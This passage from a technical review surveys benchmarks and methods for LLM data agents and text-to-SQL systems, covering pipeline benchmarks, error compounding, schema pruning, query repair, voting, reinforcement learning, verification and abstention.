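These tests leave out some of the work that an API requires. Elder and colleagues did the joins in advance for the general and specialized functions, because models were already struggling without having to do them. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) required agents to combine data from databases, files, documents and video. The best agent got 66.34% of the 410 tasks right, and joins lowered accuracy for all six models tested. The API tests also take their correct answers from BIRD's reference queries, so they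 probably inherit some of BIRD's errors.

### Why is there so little evidence on live external APIs?

In both API studies, the functions ran on the researchers' own machines and read from fixed databases. Elder and colleagues explain that company APIs are often private and hard to share, and that some outside services charge for access, so other researchers could not easily repeat a test that used them. Naik and colleagues add that the behaviour of external APIs changes over time. An answer that was correct when researchers wrote the test may be wrong a year later. The Data Agent Benchmark leaves out external APIs.

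Local copies make the scores repeatable, but they leave out much of what makes outside services difficult. A real service may rename a field, limit the number of requests or stop responding halfway through a job. The scores above are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would cope with such a service.

### Building a whole pipeline

Data teams also build pipelines that run every day and produce tables for other people to query. *ELT-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents can build one from start to finish. An ELT (extract, load, transform) pipeline copies data from its sources into a warehouse and turns it into useful tables. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) audited and corrected this benchmark in *ELT-Bench-Verified*.

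*DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks based on code that professional data engineers wrote for real use. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers data science in 15 fields, with 102 tasks from the financial technology company Ant Group and 242 that a language model drafted and experts refined.

| Benchmark | What the agent must build | How it is scored | Best result |
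|---|---|---|---|
| ELT-Bench | 100 pipelines that load data into a Snowflake warehouse and produce 203 finished tables | A finished table passes only if all its columns match the reference | 32.5% of tables, on the corrected version |
| DataClawEval | 100 data-processing jobs, each for one of five database or processing systems | 0 to 100 points, usually 70% for the output and 30% for how the agent worked | 74.9 points, by GPT-5.5 |
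| AgenticDataBench | 344 analyses that produce tables, predictions, charts or text | A score from 0 to 1, with a method suited to each type of output | 48.8%, by Kimi-K2.5 in Codex |

The scores are not comparable with each other. DataClawEval gives partial credit, so an average of 74.9 points does not mean three-quarters of the jobs were correct.

DataClawEval's test data guards against wrong programs that happen to give the right result. Experts added a mistake to each correct program, and the two versions had to produce different outputs on the test data. If the outputs matched, the researchers revised the data.

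On ELT-Bench, loading data is now much easier for agents than transforming it. In the original study, an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.5 loaded the data correctly in 37% of the pipelines and produced 1% of the finished tables correctly. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness, the figures were 96% and 22.7%. The agent loads data by setting up ready-made connectors that fetch it, so the 96% does not measure whether the agent could handle API pagination by itself.

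Zanoli and colleagues then examined 660 columns that did not match the reference and found that the agent was at fault in 67% of them. Half of the agent's errors were faulty SQL logic, such as the wrong aggregation, and another 36% were the wrong type of join, typically one that dropped valid rows.

The benchmark was at fault in the remaining 33%. In one case, the agent calculated the growth rate of Aruba's economy as 0.0441, while the reference had 4.41, because the task did not say whether to use a decimal or a percentage. Correcting the scoring and removing 30 unreliable columns raised the agent's score from 22.7% to 32.5%. In a real pipeline, a mismatch like this could still cause errors, because the next program might read 0.0441 as a percentage.

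AgenticDataBench points to similar weaknesses. Sun and colleagues found that data analysis, which includes statistical calculations and summaries, caused more failures than any other kind of work, and that aligning and merging data was among the agents' weakest skills. A language model assigned these categories, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Many faulty pipelines gave no warning. Meng and colleagues ran 16 models on the 100 DataClawEval tasks, and 292 of the 1,600 runs scored below 50 points. In 102 of these, the program finished and wrote an output table with the wrong contents. In a daily pipeline, the next job would read that table as if it were correct.

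Agents often check their output too little to catch such errors. Claude Opus 4.8 earned only 42.4% of the points available for checking its own output, for example by counting rows or inspecting totals. Two language models that graded the same work from the written record gave it more than 80%, partly because they credited checks that the agent had described without confirming the results.

Results also varied between runs. When Meng and colleagues ran the tasks three times, the model Hy3 solved 75.5% of them at least once but only 49.0% all three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the four models they tested this way, with a gap of about eight percentage points between the two rates. An agent that rebuilds or repairs a pipeline without supervision needs to succeed consistently, which is what the lower rate measures.

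Some failures came from the harness or its time limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.7% on AgenticDataBench in one harness but 31.6% in Codex, where it often stopped before producing a solution. However, when Sun and colleagues raised the limits for tasks that had run out of time or steps, scores did not improve significantly, and the agents mostly continued in unproductive loops.

### How errors add up

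Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. If each step is right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake spoils the result, then the chance that all n steps are right is

$$P = p^n$$

If each step is right 95% of the time, a ten-step pipeline succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and a twenty-step pipeline about 36%. For a ten-step pipeline to succeed 95% of the time, each step has to be right about 99.5% of the time.

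This calculation doesn't hold if the agent checks its work between steps and can detect and repair a mistake before going on. If the checks catch four out of five mistakes and the agent fixes all of those, each step is right 99% of the time, and ten steps succeed about 90% of the time.

A check helps only if it can reveal the mistake. An agent that has fetched only one page of the shop's orders can recount them and still get 100. Comparing that count with the total of 240 in the API response would show that orders are missing.

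Mistakes also cluster when several results depend on the same step. On the corrected version of ELT-Bench, the agent got about three-quarters of the columns right, and a finished table has about 12 columns on average. If the errors had been independent, about 3% of 12-column tables would have been completely right, but 32.5% of all tables passed. Some of the gap arises because tables vary in size. Much of the rest probably arises because one wrong join can make many columns in the same table wrong without affecting other tables.

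*AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced how such errors spread. Its agents received 58 questions about three invented companies, grouped into one brief per company, and could reuse results between questions. At one company, customers described the same login problem differently after a software update. An agent that counts this as two problems will also get later answers about the number of support requests wrong.

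The best agent scored 0.82 out of 1. Across the four setups analysed in detail, 29% of the lost points came from questions that failed because the agent reused an incorrect result from another question. Including the original mistakes, these chains of errors accounted for 42.2% of the lost points.

### Long analyses

Errors can spread further in a long conversation. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 68 analyses totaling 2,225 requests, or about 33 per analysis. Later requests depend on earlier ones, and the assumptions keep changing.

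In an analysis of Netflix's markets, for example, the user changes the definition of a long film for request 18 only. In request 24, the user goes back to the scores from request 12, which were calculated before the user introduced a penalty. The agent has to track which definitions and results apply to each request.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 48.45% of answers correct on average. Across the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of an analysis. Accumulated mistakes are not the only cause, since later requests draw on more of the earlier work and can be harder in themselves.

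Even so, 52% to 69% of each model's failures involved keeping track of earlier work. The most common kind was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong earlier result. Forgetting earlier information was less common. The agents also took fewer steps per request as the analysis went on, an average of 4.3 fewer by the end, which left less room for checking.

The researchers then cleared the agent's stored variables and intermediate results once during each analysis. The agent still had the conversation and could rebuild what it needed. Accuracy rose slightly in analyses where the agent had been doing poorly and fell substantially where it had been doing well.

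This suggests that starting over can remove old mistakes but also throws away correct work. Part of the pattern may be chance, because the researchers grouped the analyses by how well the agent had done without a reset. An unusually bad run tends to be followed by a better one even if nothing else changes.

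## Which methods make generated queries more accurate?

Developers can try to prevent errors at every step between the question and the answer. They can improve the database description they give the model, have the model run and repair its query, choose among several queries by vote, train the model further, or have a fixed program write the SQL.

*MCI-SQL* describes a system that combines several of these methods. It reports execution accuracy on BIRD's development set after each step was added to GPT-4o.

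| Step added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o to start with | 58.67% |
| Select the relevant columns | 66.56% |
| Describe the columns more fully | 69.36% |
| Run and repair the query while writing it | 71.05% |
| Rewrite the query to follow set conventions | 72.03% |
| Vote among nine queries | 74.45% |

More than half of the gain came from information about the database. The later steps had fewer errors left to fix, so a different order would have given somewhat different gains. The researchers used the original reference queries, many of which are faulty, so gains of a point or less are weak evidence of improvement.

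Some of the gain may not carry over to real use. For example, one of the system's conventions is to calculate age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. By that rule, someone born in December 2000 turned 26 on 1 January 2026, at least 11 months early. Such a rule raises the benchmark score when the annotators used the same shortcut, but it gives users wrong ages.

### Selecting the relevant tables and columns

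A large schema can fill the model's prompt with thousands of columns irrelevant to the question. Many systems therefore remove most of the schema before generating the query, a step researchers call schema pruning or subsetting.

MCI-SQL's model writes a draft query from the full schema. A program keeps the columns in the draft and any others with similar meanings or the same data, then discards the rest. The model writes the final query from the shorter schema. For the shop's question about shipped revenue, the draft would use the orders and shipments tables, so the program would discard the customers table. This step raised accuracy by 7.9 points, but it also gave the model example values from the columns, which probably account for part of the gain.

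Pruning is risky because no later step can make up for a missing column. If pruning removes the shipments table, the model can only add up all the orders. Luoma and Kumar (2026) measured this risk in *A Comparative Evaluation of Schema Subsetting* by testing the pruning code from seven published systems on databases with a few dozen to tens of thousands of columns. They also built their own method, SKALPEL, which compares descriptions of the things in the question with descriptions of the tables.

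The table shows how often three of the methods kept everything the reference query needed, and how much of the schema they kept.

| Method | Under 100 columns: kept everything needed | Share of columns kept | 2,500 to 50,000 columns: kept everything needed | Share of columns kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 50% | 13% | 46% | about 0.01% |
| RSL-SQL | 86% | 35% | 84% | 1% |
| SKALPEL | 91% | 83% | 88% | 23% |

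Accuracy can be roughly no higher than the share of questions for which a method keeps every table and column the query needs. DIN-SQL's selection would therefore limit a model to about 50% accuracy on small databases, even if the model could answer more questions with the full schema.

Luoma and Kumar had seven language models write queries from the pruned schemas. Most pruning methods lowered accuracy by 3% to 10% on smaller databases. On large ones, some raised it by up to 2% to 7%, and others left it about the same but used fewer tokens. Pruning can also use more tokens than it saves. The CHESS system's method, which examines columns one at a time, used over five million tokens per question on databases with 1,000 to 2,500 columns.

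Other studies report larger benefits. *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (2025) reports that its system scored 35.28% on Spider 2.0-Snow, and 24.49% without its method of selecting tables and columns. *Rethinking Schema Linking* (2025) describes a method that searches both tables first and columns first. It was more accurate than providing the full schema even on BIRD and Spider, and closed half the gap between the full schema and a perfect selection. Pruning therefore seems worthwhile when the schema is very large or when the method rarely drops a needed column.

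Even a perfect selection leaves many questions unsolved, as *EviLink*'s test showed.

### Describing and profiling the data

A column called "money" could hold dollars or cents, and the schema does not show which. MCI-SQL therefore prepares a description of each column before it receives any questions. The description covers the column's meaning, minimum and maximum values, typical text format, and other columns with similar or identical contents. The system adds example values once a question arrives.

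The program also checks which columns determine others. In the shop's shipments table, each shipment belongs to one order, but order 101 has two shipments. With this information, a model could predict that joining the tables will produce duplicates.

These fuller descriptions raised accuracy by 2.8 points. The value ranges and text formats mattered most, since removing them lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 62.0% on BIRD Mini-Dev. Adding row counts, counts of empty fields or the lengths of values lowered accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points. Preparing one database took about an hour and cost 23 cents.

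Profiling can also compare columns that a model might confuse. *DexterSQL* (Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical database whose patient and examination tables each have a column called Diagnosis. Patient 1 is diagnosed with SLE in the patient table, but with SLE and PSS in the examination table.

The system looks for such pairs of columns, then measures how far their values overlap, how many records match when it joins the tables, and how often the matched values agree. A language model turns these measurements into a short note, for example that questions about a patient's final diagnosis should use the patient table. When a question involves either column, the system adds the note to the prompt.

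The measurements show that one table has a single diagnosis per patient and the other can have several, but the language model has to infer that the single one is the final diagnosis. Profiling therefore cannot replace someone who knows the data, especially when a business rule determines which column is right.

DexterSQL also learns from its mistakes. It answers training questions that have reference queries, has a model explain each mismatch, and discards explanations that apply to only one database. It then turns recurring mistakes into rules for correcting later queries. For example, one rule tells the model to convert one of two whole numbers to a decimal before dividing them. Without this conversion, a query for the ratio of one examination with PSS to two with SLE may return 0 instead of 0.5. If the reference queries share a mistake, however, the system can turn that mistake into a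 rule too.

DexterSQL scored 70.4% on BIRD's development set with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 64.9% for the best earlier method using the same model. Profiling alone accounts for only part of this 5.5-point gain, because the system also writes queries in three different ways. With GPT-5.2, DexterSQL scored 72.9%.

Matching words in the question to values stored in the database also helped, adding 7.3 points for Qiu and colleagues' small medical model, and access to past queries added about 13 points in MEM-SQL.

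### Running the query and repairing it

A model that can run its query can use the database's response to correct it. MCI-SQL sends the model a different instruction for each of four responses:

- If the database returns an error, the model receives the error message and fixes the query.
- If the query returns no rows or a count of zero, the model checks the format of the values, searches more loosely and reconsiders the join. A search for school number "40", for example, may need "0040".
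- If the query returns an empty value (null), the model considers whether it chose the wrong column. The instruction warns it not to hide the problem by filtering out empty values.
- If the query returns ordinary rows, the model sees the first few and decides whether they look right.

The model breaks difficult questions into parts and checks a query for each part before combining them. Repair added 1.7 points.

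The gain is small partly because a wrong total usually produces the fourth response. The database returns 330 just as it would return 230, and the figure gives the model little evidence against a join it had already judged correct.

Akbaş, Nehrozoğlu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of this in *Enterprise Text-to-SQL*. They tested the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 621 BEAVER questions and gave it the correct tables, column mappings and join columns. One setup wrote each query in a single call. The other, MAC-SQL, split the work among three agents, one of which retried up to three times after an error or an empty result.

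| Outcome | Single call | MAC-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 16.7% | 2.7% |
| Wrong table or column, or other SQL error | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| Wrong or empty result | 53.1% | 75.0% |
| Correct | 11.4% | 12.7% |

With MAC-SQL, errors in the first two rows fell by 23 points, but correct answers rose by only 1.3 points. An increase in wrong or empty results accounted for nearly all of the difference. MAC-SQL also selects tables and breaks down the question, so repair may not explain the whole pattern. But none of SAL's attempts to repair wrong results succeeded, which fits the same pattern.

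Repair can also replace a correct result with a wrong one. Suppose someone asks how much a customer called "An" has spent, and the shop has no such customer. An empty result is correct, but a repair that loosens the search would find Ana and return 150. This is worse for the person who asked, because the wrong total looks like an answer.

### Voting among several queries

A system can also write several queries, run them all and return the most common result. MCI-SQL writes nine queries, five from the full column descriptions and four from shorter ones. This voting raised its accuracy from 72.03% to 74.45%, but the gain was smaller on harder questions.

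Voting would work far better if the queries failed independently. If each of nine queries had a probability p of being correct, the chance that at least five were correct would be

$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

For p = 0.72, this is about 92%, far above the 74.45% that MCI-SQL achieved. The calculation wrongly assumes that every question is equally hard. A model tends to get some questions right and others wrong on nearly every attempt, and voting cannot help much with either kind.

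Queries generated for the same question often share the same mistake because they come from the same model and the same description of the database. If the model wrongly takes "revenue from shipped orders" to call for a join, six of nine queries may return 330 and three may return 230, so a majority vote selects 330. A wide majority shows that the model interprets the question consistently, but its interpretation may still be wrong.

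In *SERL-SQL*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model with 14 billion parameters make 16 attempts at each question in BIRD's development set. At least one attempt was correct on 74.97% of the questions, but the majority answer was correct on only 65.25%, so majority voting rejected a correct query on almost one question in ten.

Generated queries are less likely to share mistakes when each is based on different information. In *MCI-SQL*, voting reached at most 73.60% accuracy with only the full descriptions, and 74.96% with 17 queries generated from a mix of full and shorter descriptions. *CA-SQL* (2026) similarly bases each query on a different selection of tables and columns. This helps when the mistake comes from the schema description, but not when the question is ambiguous or depends on a rule that none of the descriptions include.

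### Training a model on the results of its queries

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. In SERL-SQL, the model writes a query, receives the database's response and revises the query over several rounds. A program then compares the result of the final query with that of the reference query. The reward is 1 for a match, 0 for a wrong result and −1 for output in the wrong format.

The model makes several attempts at each question, and training favours those that did better than the rest. The program calculates an advantage for each attempt:

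$$A_n = \frac{R_n - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where R is the reward and std is the standard deviation across the attempts (the program also adds a tiny constant to the bottom of the fraction so that it never divides by zero). Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the shop question, and two return 230 and six return 330. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write queries like the correct ones and less likely to write queries like the others.

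These rewards apply to a whole attempt, which may contain several queries. SERL-SQL therefore uses a second copy of the model that is also given the database's response to each query. This copy estimates how likely each part of the query is given that response, and SERL-SQL uses the estimate to strengthen or weaken the training signal by up to 20%. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 74.95% on BIRD's development set with this step and 71.94% without it.

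Both scores probably overstate how often a user would get the right answer. Liu and colleagues picked the attempt with the highest reward out of 16, and the only reward they define depends on the reference answer. A user's question has no reference answer, so a deployed system would have to choose among its attempts some other way, such as voting, which gave this model the 65.25% reported above.

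With a faulty reference, training pushes the model away from the correct query. If the annotator for the shop question had written the faulty join, the reference answer would be 330. The six wrong attempts would then each have an advantage of +0.58, and the two correct ones −1.73.

SERL-SQL's examples include a doubtful reference query of this kind. The question asks how many times in total users marked a person's posts as favourites, but the reference uses SUM(DISTINCT FavoriteCount), which adds equal counts only once. A model that wrote a correct sum would therefore get no reward whenever two of the posts had equal counts.

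The MCI-SQL paper found signs that such faults affect trained models. It compared its system with Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, on the 412 BIRD questions it had corrected.

| System | Questions that needed no correction | 412 questions before correction | The same questions after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B | 78.52% | 41.99% | 43.93% |
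| MCI-SQL | 82.08% | 44.66% | 65.78% |

Arctic was 3.6 points behind on the questions that needed no correction, so its smaller size seems unlikely to explain the whole 22-point gap on the corrected ones. It may have learned patterns from faulty reference queries in its training data. But the team that built MCI-SQL also made the corrections, so its judgment of what counts as correct may have favoured its own system.

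Clean references, such as the verified data that Zhu and colleagues used to train Kimi K2.6, avoid this problem. But the gains from reinforcement learning do not carry over easily to harder databases. SERL-SQL's largest model scored 76.56% on BIRD's development set but 26.78% on the SQLite tasks in Spider 2.0. Its most common remaining errors were in joins.

### Leaving the SQL to a program

Some systems don't require the model to write joins. *CoeusBI* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Chinese technology company Baidu uses for data analysis. In one of Baidu's business lines, 90.8% of the reference queries contain joins.

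Before any question arrives, an agent in CoeusBI turns complex joins into views. A view is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. For the shop, it could look like this:

```sql
CREATE VIEW order_facts AS
SELECT o.order_id, c.name AS customer, o.amount,
       EXISTS (
           SELECT 1
           FROM shipments AS s
           WHERE s.order_id = o.order_id
       ) AS shipped
FROM orders AS o
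JOIN customers AS c
    ON c.customer_id = o.customer_id;
```

The view has one row per order, with the customer's name, the amount and whether the order has shipped. When someone asks a question, CoeusBI searches for the relevant view and columns. The model then writes a short structured request, called an intermediate representation, instead of SQL. In simplified form, the request for shipped revenue would be:

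```yaml
view: order_facts
calculate: sum of amount
keep_if: shipped
```

A compiler, a program that translates one formal language into another by fixed rules, turns the request into SQL:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM order_facts
WHERE shipped;
```

The result is 230, and the model could not have counted order 101 twice. If the user then asks for Ben's share, an agent recognizes the follow-up and adds a condition to the existing request. The compiler can produce SQL for different database systems, such as MySQL and ClickHouse, so the model does not need to know each system's variant.

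Thousands of people at Baidu use CoeusBI every day, in businesses including search, video and advertising. Lian and colleagues report that it improved on existing methods in accuracy, token use and user satisfaction, on both public and company data. As with Uber's tool, the number of users is weak evidence of how often the answers are right.

With this method, accuracy depends on how the views are built. If the agent builds order_facts with one row per shipment, every revenue total will be inflated, however simple the final query. The views are also very wide, which makes it harder to choose the right column. One group at Baidu averages 219 columns per view. Combined tables also don't suit every question. *Exploring Database Normalization Effects on SQL Generation* (2025) tested eight models on combined and separate tables and found that the better design depended on whether a question retrieved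 records or aggregated them.

A compiler can also make generated queries less accurate. When Khoeurn and colleagues replaced the QUVI agent's compiler with a simple lookup of names, accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, with a statistically significant difference in six. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the SQLite tasks, for example, accuracy was 88.4% with the lookup and 80.0% with the compiler. The lookup also used about 40% fewer prompt tokens.

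In the BigQuery tests, 67 of the 436 metrics did not compile or run. In one case, a question about hurricanes needed a filter on states, but the compiler had no link between the two tables and dropped the filter without a warning. The model usually discarded the compiled SQL and wrote its own, so it spent time on the tool for little benefit. When Gemini built on the compiled SQL, its answers were correct 97% of the time, but it did so on only about 10 of 197 tasks per run.

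These results are compatible with Baidu's because CoeusBI prepares the joins in advance and uses the compiled SQL as the final query, while the other agent had to piece together what its compiler could not express. A compiler seems most useful when people ask a predictable range of questions and someone maintains the views. For unusual questions, a strong model given the real table and column names may do better.

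### What does the extra accuracy cost?

Most of these methods need more model calls, which take time and money. MCI-SQL takes about 92 seconds and costs about 10 cents per query, and it spends 80 of those seconds writing and repairing the SQL.

Akbaş and colleagues compared the computing resources that four methods used on a single graphics processor. The table shows their results on BEAVER, again with the correct tables, column mappings and join columns supplied.

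| Method | Model calls per question | Correct | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed example in the prompt | 1 | 11.4% | 17 seconds | 7,300 |
| DAIL-SQL, which picks examples similar to the question | 1 | 10.5% | 9 seconds | 2,600 |
| DIN-SQL, which works in four stages | 4 | 9.0% | 86 seconds | 12,500 |
| MAC-SQL, which uses three agents | 2 to 5 | 12.7% | 59 seconds | 5,400 |

MAC-SQL took more than six times as long as DAIL-SQL and answered about 14 more of the 621 questions correctly. On BIRD, it scored 53.5% to DAIL-SQL's 50.7% and used four times as many tokens. On the simpler Spider 1.0, DAIL-SQL was the most accurate, with 78.7% to MAC-SQL's 74.0%. When the systems had to find the BEAVER tables themselves, MAC-SQL took nearly three minutes per question and scored 3.7%, below the 5.0% of the method with one fixed example. Extra steps did not guarantee a better answer in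 this study, though the methods date from 2023 and 2024 and newer agents explore databases more effectively.

Model choice can matter as much as the method. In *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026) ran ten models in the same simple agent on eight BIRD questions, chosen because nearly all the models could answer them. The fastest model, GPT-4o, averaged 6.6 seconds per question, and the slowest, GLM-5, averaged 79.6 seconds.

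Four of the ten models show the trade-off:

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 6.6 seconds | 1.07 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 8.4 seconds | 0.44 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 11.4 seconds | 3.88 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 12.6 seconds | 3.59 cents |

On these easy questions, Gemini 3 Flash was as accurate as the Claude models at about an eighth of the cost. The agent asked the model to check each query's syntax before running it, which took 42% to 72% of the total time. For simple queries that scan little data, it may be faster to run the query and let the database report any syntax error.

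A cheaper method makes sense for simple questions on small, clearly named databases, and for any task where a more expensive method performs no better. More elaborate methods are easier to justify when they give the model information it lacks, such as which columns in a huge schema are relevant.

The balance changes with the amount of data. When Eizaguirre and colleagues made a test database 100 times larger, one complex query took 13 times as long to run. A failed query then wastes computing time as well as tokens, so a more accurate model can be cheaper overall. They calculate the expected cost of a correct answer as

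$$\text{cost per correct answer} = \frac{C}{p}$$

where C is the cost of one attempt and p is the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 1 cent and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs 2 cents on average. The formula assumes that the user keeps trying until the answer is right. Someone who receives 330 for the shop's revenue and has no reason to doubt it will stop after one attempt, and the cost of acting on the wrong figure does not appear in the calculation.

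## Can a wrong query be caught before its answer is used?

No automatic check can catch every wrong query, because a program has no access to what the user had in mind. Checks that catch many wrong queries also tend to reject many correct ones, while checks that rarely raise false alarms catch only a few kinds of mistake.

### Checking the plan before it becomes SQL

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VeriPIE*, describe a system in which the model writes a plan in a strict format, and a program checks the plan before any SQL exists. The format is called QuerySketch. Each numbered step names one operation, such as reading a table, filtering, joining or adding up, and lists the columns that the step passes on. A simplified plan for the shop's revenue from shipped orders could look like this:

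```
#1 = Scan Table [ orders ]
     Output [ order_id, amount ];
#2 = Scan Table [ shipments ]
     Output [ order_id ];
#3 = Join [ #1, #2 ]
     Predicate [ #1.order_id = #2.order_id ]
     Output [ amount ];
#4 = Aggregate [ #3 ]
     Output [ SUM(amount) AS revenue ]
```

The checker is written in Lean, a programming language also used to verify mathematical proofs. It first confirms that the text follows the format, then traces every column back to a table and checks the data types, the grouping and the columns in the final output. If step 1 passed on only order_id, the checker would reject step 3 because amount would be missing. It would also reject a step that compared incompatible types. Once a plan passes, another program translates it into SQL.

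The plan above passes these checks but still returns the double-counted total of 330. The checker establishes only that a plan is a valid computation on the schema, which may not be the computation the user wanted. Jha and colleagues also have not proved that the translation into SQL always preserves the plan's meaning.

When a plan fails, the checker returns a message that identifies the fault, and the model revises the plan, which then goes through the same checks. For a question about stadiums without any concert, the model's first plans contained type errors. After receiving the messages, it wrote a plan with a NOT EXISTS condition that produced a correct query. These repairs raised accuracy on Spider 1.0 by only 0.29 percentage points, about three of 1,034 questions.

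Repairing a query can also introduce a silent error. *Post-SQLFix* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the district of the account linked to order 33333. The model's first query used a column from a table it had not joined. When instructed to add the join, the model did so but dropped the condition on the order number. The new query ran and returned the district of every account.

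The system compares the filters before and after each repair, so it rejected this revision and the model restored the condition. The comparison protects only the conditions in the first query, so it would not have caught the error if the model had left out the order number from the start.

### Searching for data on which two queries differ

VeriPIE writes 16 candidates for each question, eight as plans and eight directly as SQL. It runs them and groups the ones that return the same result. It then searches for small databases on which candidates in the same group would return different results. It uses SpotIt's search method but compares the candidates with each other, so it needs no reference query.

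If every order at the shop had shipped in one parcel, the join query and the EXISTS query would return the same total and be grouped together. The search allows two rows per table, so it can test a database with one order of 100 and two shipments. On that database, the join query returns 200 and the EXISTS query returns 100, so they go into separate groups.

The search cannot show which query is right. VeriPIE ranks the groups mainly by size. If the evidence conflicts, it compares the leading candidates using rules drawn from the question, such as which columns the answer should contain. It could still choose a query with the join if most candidates used it. Finding no difference between two queries is also inconclusive, because they might differ on a larger database. Some pairs remain undecided because the search reaches its eight-second limit or cannot translate the SQL.

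On the same candidates, VeriPIE's full selection method got 72.05% of the Spider questions right and selection by query results alone got 71.28%, a difference of eight questions.

### What is a shortlist of two queries worth?

VeriPIE can return its two best queries instead of one. Jha and colleagues compared it with other systems on Spider 1.0, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. They counted a query as correct only if it returned the same results as the reference query on several test databases.

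| System | First query correct | At least one of two correct | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriPIE | 72.05% | 78.43% | 40 seconds |
| DIN-SQL | 71.86% | 74.66% | 12 seconds |
| DeepEye | 65.67% | 69.05% | 35 seconds |

VeriPIE's first query was correct on 745 questions (72.05%), two more than DIN-SQL. On another 66 questions, the first query was wrong but the second was correct, so a user who always chose correctly between them would reach 78.43%. Both queries were wrong on the remaining 223. A user who switched to the second query in all 66 cases would still gain nothing if they also replaced a correct first query with a wrong second one 66 times, which is a mistake on only 9% of the correct first queries.

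DIN-SQL got its second query by running the whole system again, which may often produce the same query. VeriPIE picks its two queries from different groups, so some of its advantage probably comes from offering two that differ. On BIRD, VeriPIE's shortlist scored 73.73% and DeepEye's scored 73.66%.

A shortlist would be more useful if it came with an example for which the two queries give different answers. The shop's owner may not be able to read SQL but can easily say whether an order of 100 shipped in two parcels should count as 100 or 200. Jha and colleagues propose showing users such examples but have not tested the idea.

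### Asking a model whether a query is right

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *NL2SQL-BUGs*, tested whether language models can recognize a wrong query that runs without an error. Their benchmark has 2,018 pairs of questions and queries based on BIRD. Of the queries, 1,019 are correct and 999 have an error in meaning, which experts labelled by type. Six models judged the queries and were right about 75% of the time on average. Three of them show how the balance varies:

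| Model | Wrong queries it rejected | Correct queries it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.2% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.3% | 86.2% |

Half of the benchmark's queries are wrong, which makes warnings look more trustworthy than they would be in normal use. If a system wrote 1,000 queries and 800 were correct, a judge with GPT-4o's error rates would reject 171 of the 200 wrong queries and 252 of the correct ones, so about 60% of its warnings would be false.

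The models also had to name the kind of error. The following figures give the share of cases in which they named it correctly. This differs from the share of queries they rejected, because a model can reject a query for the wrong reason.

| Kind of error | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Condition from the question left out | 67% | 71% |
| Wrong join condition | 58% | 48% |
| Wrong stored value | 49% | 41% |
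| Wrong aggregate function or misuse of one | 35% | 37% |
| Wrong column | 33% | 29% |
| Missing clause, such as GROUP BY | 19% | 18% |
| Missing or unnecessary DISTINCT | 7% | 5% |
| Wrong type of join, such as one that drops unmatched rows | 0% | 0% |

The models did best when the question mentioned something that the query lacked. They did worst on the errors that duplicate or drop rows.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones are probably better, but there is little evidence on them, and *DataTrace* (2026), a November paper on tracing database faults to their causes, still cites the 75% figure. *ErrorLLM* (2026) presents a model trained to label SQL errors. It scored zero on errors in subqueries and operators because its list of error types doesn't include them.

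A model is much worse at judging queries it wrote itself. In *SQLens*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write queries for BIRD and then asked it whether each one answered the question. It rejected only 10% of the wrong queries it had written from a basic prompt, and between 8% and 43% of those it had written within three more elaborate systems. In NL2SQL-BUGs, the same model rejected 86% of wrong queries written by other systems, though the prompts and scoring also differed. Still, a model that misread the question when writing a query is likely to misread it again when checking.

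When Gong and colleagues asked the model to debug its queries without further evidence, it fixed 22 wrong queries and broke 21 correct ones. When they gave it warnings from the database and from targeted questions to the model, it fixed 66 and broke 16.

### Declining to answer

A system that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Two figures describe the result:

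$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

If the system in the 1,000-query example withholds every answer that the judge rejects, it gives 577 answers, of which 29 are wrong. Coverage falls from 100% to 58%, and the error rate among the answers given falls from 20% to 5%. A stricter judge would lower both figures further. Neither figure means much alone, since a system that withholds every answer makes no errors.

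*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies abstention to schema linking, the step in which a model lists the tables or columns that a question needs. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model assigns probabilities close to 100% to right and wrong choices alike, so these probabilities don't help identify errors. The team instead trained small classifiers that use the model's internal state, as it writes each piece of a name, to predict whether the list goes wrong at that piece. They set the warning threshold on examples with known answers.

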